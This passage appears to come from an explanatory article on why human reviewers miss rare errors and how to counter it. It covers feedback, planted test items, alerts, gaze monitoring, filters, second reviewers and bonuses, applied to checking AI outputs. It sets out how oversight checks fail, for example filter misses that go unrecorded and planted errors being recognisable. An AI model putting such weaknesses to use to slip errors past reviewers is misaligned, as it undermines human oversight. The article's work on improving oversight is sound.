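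The feedback probably teaches people how rare the targets are. If 2 images in 100 contain a target, a searcher who gets feedback learns 98 times that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, she may take her long run of "no target" answers as a sign that she is overlooking something. Caruso and colleagues describe a study of road hazards by Song and Wolfe in which people became less willing to report a hazard when hazards were rare, but only if they received feedback. Lyu and colleagues found the same with novices and experts who looked for cancerous blood cells.

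The combined estimate compares different studies, so those that gave feedback may also have differed in other ways. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that some studies that found small shifts went unpublished. Feedback that summarized a whole block of items had no reliable effect, but all six estimates of this effect came from one publication. A weekly list of missed errors might therefore be less effective than item-by-item feedback at teaching a reviewer that errors are rare, though researchers have barely tested this.

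Misleading feedback can have the opposite effect. When Schwark and colleagues told people that some of their correct "no target" answers were misses, those people became more willing to report targets and detected more of them. In a mammogram search task that Caruso and colleagues also describe, exaggerated feedback about misses made people report targets too readily. An employer who gave staff false feedback would be deceiving them and would have to deal with the extra false alarms.

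### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. In their simulated baggage search, people missed 20% of targets when half of the bags contained one and 46% when only 2% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that neither forcing people to respond more slowly nor having two people search together helped. Detection increased only when the researchers inserted short bursts in which half of the bags contained a target and people received feedback, and gave no feedback during the longer periods when targets were rare.

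The bursts made people more willing to report a target, and this lasted into the next period of rare targets. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) showed that trained staff also miss rare targets. Caruso and colleagues cite it as further evidence that the effect of a burst persists.

The bursts also increased false alarms, which can add a lot of work when errors are rare. Suppose a similar burst moves the reviewer of AI-drafted replies from a strict criterion back to her original one, so that her hit rate rises from 65% to 80% and her false alarm rate from 1.8% to 5%. If 10 of 1,000 replies are faulty, she will catch one or two more and wrongly flag about 32 more sound ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long a false alarm takes to resolve and how much harm a missed error does.

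Other methods have failed or created new problems. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, recording people on video improved their detection overall but did not reduce the effect of rarity. Taylor and colleagues removed the effect by asking people to pick the item that looked most like the target, instead of asking whether a target was present. But people then had to pick something from every display, including the great majority with no target. The effect returned when Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target.

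### Planted test items

An employer can also spread known targets, or artificial signals, through the ordinary work instead of grouping them in a burst. The idea goes back at least to 1964, when R. T. Wilkinson tested it in an inspection task, and artificial signals have improved detection in many vigilance studies. Darr suggested that they might also help by making a simple task more complex. In a study of 68 students who did a monitoring task and an inspection task, Darr found tentative evidence that complexity lowers the hit rate but reduces the decline over time.

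*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* compared bursts directly with planted items. The researchers asked 102 students to search for a letter T among similar shapes. Each student did 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which contained a T, with and without an extra 50 trials that gave feedback. For about half of the students, the extra trials came as a burst in which half contained a T. For the others, they were scattered through the session and all contained a T.

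Both methods increased detection on the ordinary trials by a similar amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The researchers concluded that people had become better at telling targets from other items. But with false alarms this close to zero, a change in people's criterion for reporting a target could have produced the same results.

A later experiment provides better evidence because it tracked eye movements. In it, 32 people searched for either a T or an O among 24 items. Planted items raised the hit rate on ordinary trials from 68.0% to 75.6%. The share of targets that people never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, which accounts for about five of the eight points gained. People looked at about as many items as before when there was no target, but they had learned from the planted items to look first at items that resembled the target the researchers planted most often.

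Planting test items is useful only if they resemble the real errors. In another experiment with the same two letters, 160 people saw different mixtures of planted targets. Detection improved most for a letter that appeared in all the planted trials, and not at all for one that never appeared. It still improved a little for a letter that appeared in only a fifth of them, so an employer may not need to plant equal numbers of every kind of error, but should include each kind that matters.

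If an employer plants only wrong figures in AI-written summaries, reviewers may learn to check the figures first and pay less attention to whether a summary leaves out an important warning. Their hit rate on planted errors would rise while they continued to miss omissions, so it would increasingly overstate how well they check. Reviewers can also recognize planted errors by their style or timing, without checking the content.

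Many countries require airports to plant images of threats in X-rays of passengers' bags. A screener who reports one learns immediately that it was artificial. In the United States, a screener whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training. Airports use planted images mainly to train and assess staff, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* suggests that the images may also help screeners find real threats. The high hit rates on planted images, described earlier, don't show that the images have this effect. To test for it, a trial would have to vary how often the software plants images and test screeners with realistic threats that the software did not create.

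Planted items also add work. To raise prevalence from 1% to 10% in a batch of 1,000 outputs, an employer would have to add 100 outputs with planted errors, giving reviewers 10% more to check. Raising it to 2% would take only about 10. Someone also has to remove every planted error, including those the reviewer missed, before the work reaches a customer.

The last experiment in the series tested whether planted items help because they come with feedback or because they make targets seem more common, and the results favoured the second explanation. An employer may therefore get much of the benefit without interrupting reviewers with feedback after every planted error, though feedback would still help them learn what they missed.

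### A field experiment on labelling rare events

Many AI systems learn from examples that people have labelled, so errors that labellers miss can become errors in the system. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* tested remedies on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images.

The paper first reanalysed laboratory data from students who classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. In one group, 39 students saw blocks in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells were cancerous. Another 57 saw mostly blocks with 10% or 90%. The researchers told the students the prevalence before each block and gave no feedback during the main part of the experiment. Students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when these were rarer, and missed 51.1% when prevalence was 10%.

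The researchers then pooled seven judgements of each image and took the majority answer. This reduced misses in most conditions but slightly increased them at 10% prevalence. A majority vote corrects a miss only if most people spot the target. If seven people each miss 30% of targets independently, the majority will miss about 13%. If each misses 51%, the majority will miss about 52%, and adding more people will make the result worse.

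The field experiment involved 290 people on DiagnosUs, an image-labelling platform. One third of the images they saw had known answers, and people received feedback on these. The researchers varied whether 20% or 50% of the known images showed cancerous cells, and whether people gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability. They divided the platform's users at random between the four combinations. The other two thirds of the images were ones the platform wanted labelled, and 20% of these showed cancerous cells in all four combinations. People had to label at least 200 images to qualify for a prize, and only their answers to the known images counted towards it.

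When half of the known images were cancerous, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the images that needed labels, but wrongly labelled more healthy cells as cancerous. Both groups received feedback, so the difference came from the mix of known images, which made cancerous cells 30% of all the images people saw, compared with 20% in the other condition.

The researchers also tried to correct the labels afterward. They used the known images to adjust people's probability estimates with this formula:

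ln[f(p) ÷ (1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] + β

Here p is the original estimate and f(p) the corrected one. The values α and β are those that best fit the known answers. If α is 1 and β is 1.1, for example, the correction triples the odds. An estimate of 30% becomes about 56%, which counts as "cancerous", while an estimate of 5% becomes only about 14%.

The researchers corrected each person's estimates separately, averaged nine people's corrected estimates for each image, and then corrected the average. The table shows approximate results for the groups in which 20% of the known images were cancerous.

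| Source of the label | Cancerous cells missed | Healthy cells wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes/no or probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected probability | 58% | 3% |
| Nine people, yes/no | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually | 55% | under 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually and as a group | 9% | 3% |

Correcting individuals' estimates made the misses worse, probably because someone who is unsure about a cell should give a fairly low probability when only a fifth of cells are cancerous, and the researchers counted anything below 50% as "healthy". If nine people each have some reason to suspect the same cell, their combined evidence is stronger than any one person's, but a simple average stays low. The final correction raised these averages, which had the same effect on how cells were classified as lowering the cut-off. With the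 example values above, any average over 25% would count as "cancerous".

Of the 750 images that needed labels, 150 showed cancerous cells. Nine people's pooled yes-or-no answers would miss about 42 of these, compared with about 14 after both corrections. The corrected labels would wrongly mark about 18 of the 600 healthy images as cancerous. Asking people for probabilities also reduced the pooled miss rate without any correction, because an average can reflect how unsure each person was.

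When the researchers trained AI systems on the labels, the errors carried over. Systems trained on nine people's yes or no answers missed 24% of cancerous cells in new images, a slightly lower share than the labels had missed. Among systems trained in the 20% condition, those trained on the fully corrected labels missed the fewest.

A manager could use the same method on any task with a supply of known answers, but the experiment leaves some doubt about how well it would work for very rare errors. One cell in five was a target, which is much more frequent than failures in a reliable system. The paper tested only one kind of judgement and did not measure whether performance changed over a session. The researchers recommend keeping two sets of known items. One should have the same proportion of targets as the real work, so that managers can measure performance, and the other can contain more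 targets to counteract the effect of rarity.

### Alerts and gaze monitoring

An alert can help a monitor find an error by showing her where or when to look. In Hitchcock and colleagues' air traffic experiment, described earlier, only warnings that were always right prevented the decline in detection.

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) tested computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious places on a mammogram. People missed fewer cancers when the software marked the right place, but missed more and raised more false alarms when it marked the wrong one. In experiments where people searched for a range of masses, the marks removed the effect of rarity, but people were more likely to misjudge a mass outside the mark.

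Alerts can therefore lower overall detection if the software misses too many errors. Suppose a reviewer catches 75% of errors without alerts. With alerts, she catches 90% of the errors that the software marks and 40% of those it doesn't. If the software marks 80% of errors, she catches 80% in total, but if it marks 60%, she catches only 70%. With these figures, alerts help only if the software marks more than 70% of errors. An employer can't tell whether alerts help by looking only at the errors the software marked, because reviewers catch those more often.

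Showing people where they have already looked has been less successful. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that this feedback seemed to help in the first of four experiments. In the other three, which changed the type of feedback or the images, it gave no benefit and sometimes made performance worse. People may already know which parts of a display they haven't looked at and have decided they don't need to look there.

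In cars with partial automation, a camera checks whether the driver is looking at the road, and an alarm sounds if she looks away for too long. Such a system could have detected the Tempe operator's long glances at her phone, but in the San Antonio crash, brief glances at the road reset the alarm. Brief glances would be less likely to prevent an alarm if the system counted the total time spent looking away over the last minute.

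Tracking a driver's gaze also can't show whether she has taken in what she sees. She may keep her eyes on the road while her mind wanders, and the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* looked at defective code without recognizing the defect. A trial of driver monitoring should therefore measure how often drivers respond to hazards in time. If it measured only how long they looked at the road, it could find a large improvement even if the monitoring prevented few crashes.

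### Filters that pass on fewer items

A filter sends only the riskiest items to a person and accepts the rest automatically. As in the earlier fact-checking example, this raises the prevalence of errors among the items the person checks, but nobody sees the errors the filter accepts. The person also has fewer items to check, so a filter should help with long hours as well as with the rarity of errors.

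Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who checks them all catches 60 of the errors. Her employer then adds a filter that sends her only 500 outputs, including 80 of the wrong ones, so errors make up 16% of what she checks instead of 1%. If she now catches 85% of the errors she sees, she will catch 68 while checking a twentieth as many outputs. But if the filter sends her only 65 of the wrong outputs, she will catch about 55 at the same rate, fewer than she caught without it.

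In the second case, the employer may think checking has improved. The reviewer's hit rate has risen, she is finding errors more often, and she has more time for each output. But the 35 errors that the filter accepted don't appear in any record of her work. Users of Anthropic's auto mode likewise get no approval request for the harmful actions that its classifier lets through.

To find the filter's misses, someone has to check a random sample of the outputs it accepts. This takes a lot of work when the filter is good. If it sends 80 of the 100 errors to the reviewer, the 9,500 outputs it accepts will contain the other 20, and a random sample of 500 will contain only about one. The employer could plant errors before the filter instead of after it, and count separately how many the filter accepts and how many the reviewer misses. The planted errors would have to resemble those the filter tends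 to miss, or the filter would seem safer than it is.

### Second reviewers

Adding a second reviewer can greatly reduce misses if the two miss different errors. Suppose each reviewer independently catches 80% of faulty replies and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones.

| Rule | Faulty replies caught | Sound replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 5% |
| Flag if either reviewer flags | 96% | 9.75% |
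| Flag only if both reviewers flag | 64% | 0.25% |

When an item is flagged if either of two reviewers flags it, misses fall from 20% to 4% but false alarms nearly double. Requiring both reviewers to flag it removes almost all false alarms but makes misses much more common. Adding reviewers under the "either flags" rule quickly increases false alarms. If nine people each have a false alarm rate of 10%, about 61% of sound items will be wrongly flagged by at least one of them.

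Some errors are hard for everyone to spot, so reviewers rarely miss errors independently. Suppose two reviewers always catch half of the faulty replies, and each catches 60% of the rest. Each then has a hit rate of 80%, but together they miss 8% of faulty replies, twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent. If only a particular test can reveal a fault, any number of people reading the code without running that test would miss it. Giving the second reviewer a different method may therefore help more than asking her to repeat what the first one did.

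People may also try less hard when they know that someone else is checking, an effect psychologists call social loafing. In 2018, Dietlind Cymek tested this with people who monitored automation either alone or with a partner. Those with a partner checked the automation less and detected fewer of its failures. In a later experiment by Cymek and colleagues, people inspected circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had inspected them. Those who followed the robot found fewer of the defects it had missed.

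A second reviewer would still help even if both people loafed somewhat. If each person's hit rate fell from 80% to 70%, the pair would still catch 91% of errors under the "either flags" rule, assuming their misses were independent. Each person's rate would have to fall to about 55% before the pair did no better than one person working alone at 80%. A smaller drop could erase the benefit if both people also find the same errors hard to spot, especially if the rarity of errors makes them less willing to flag items.

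Search experiments have given mixed results on whether a second searcher helps. Two people searching together did not reduce the tendency to miss rare targets in Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 study, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites a later study by Kunar and colleagues in which double reading did. It also warns that paying two people to do every search may be too expensive. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted targets did not improve sensitivity over double reading. Planted targets could still be useful to an employer who can't afford a second reader, because the relevant comparison would then be with a single reader.

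An employer can reduce loafing by hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second and using planted errors to measure each person's hit rate separately. The employer could also send a random sample of items to the second reviewer without telling the first which ones. The first reviewer would then have less reason to assume that someone else will catch what she misses.

### Paying people to keep checking

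Checking takes effort, and when an AI system is nearly always right, a reviewer can usually skip the check without anyone noticing. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes a model of this problem by Wharton School professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. Their main conclusion is that an employer has to pay more for consistent checking as the AI's errors become rarer.

Suppose, for example, that checking an output takes effort that a reviewer values at 10 cents, and that a check always finds any error. Her employer can't see whether she checks, so it pays her a bonus for every output that causes no visible failure. If 5% of outputs are wrong, she loses the bonus one time in 20 when she doesn't check, so the bonus must be at least $2 to make checking worthwhile. If only 0.1% are wrong, it must be at least $100, and the employer would pay nearly all of that money for outputs that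 would have been right anyway.

The employer might respond by using less AI, accepting occasional failures without human checks, or even choosing a less reliable system that keeps people more engaged. Bastani and Cachon favour systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know which outputs to check. If a system with the same overall error rate could make mistakes anywhere, people would have to check everything.

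Planted errors can make checking worthwhile however rare the AI's own errors become, because the employer knows where they are and can pay the reviewer for each one she catches. If 2% of outputs contain a planted error, a $5 bonus per catch makes a 10-cent check worthwhile and costs the employer an average of 10 cents per output. But a reviewer who flagged everything would collect every bonus, so the employer would also have to deduct something for false alarms. If she can recognize planted errors by their appearance, she will be paid for finding them and still have little reason to look for real ones.

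Some experimental evidence suggests that rewards affect detection. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward reduced the effect of a target's rarity on detection. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that intrinsic motivation can also reduce this effect, so pay may not be the only way to encourage careful checking.

The model treats checking as a choice that a reviewer makes by weighing the time and effort it takes against the reward. That fits a developer who approves commands without reading them because she has a deadline better than it fits a monitor whose attention lapses even though she is trying to watch. A larger bonus might make the monitor try harder, but in the experiments with late rewards described earlier, performance recovered only partly or briefly.
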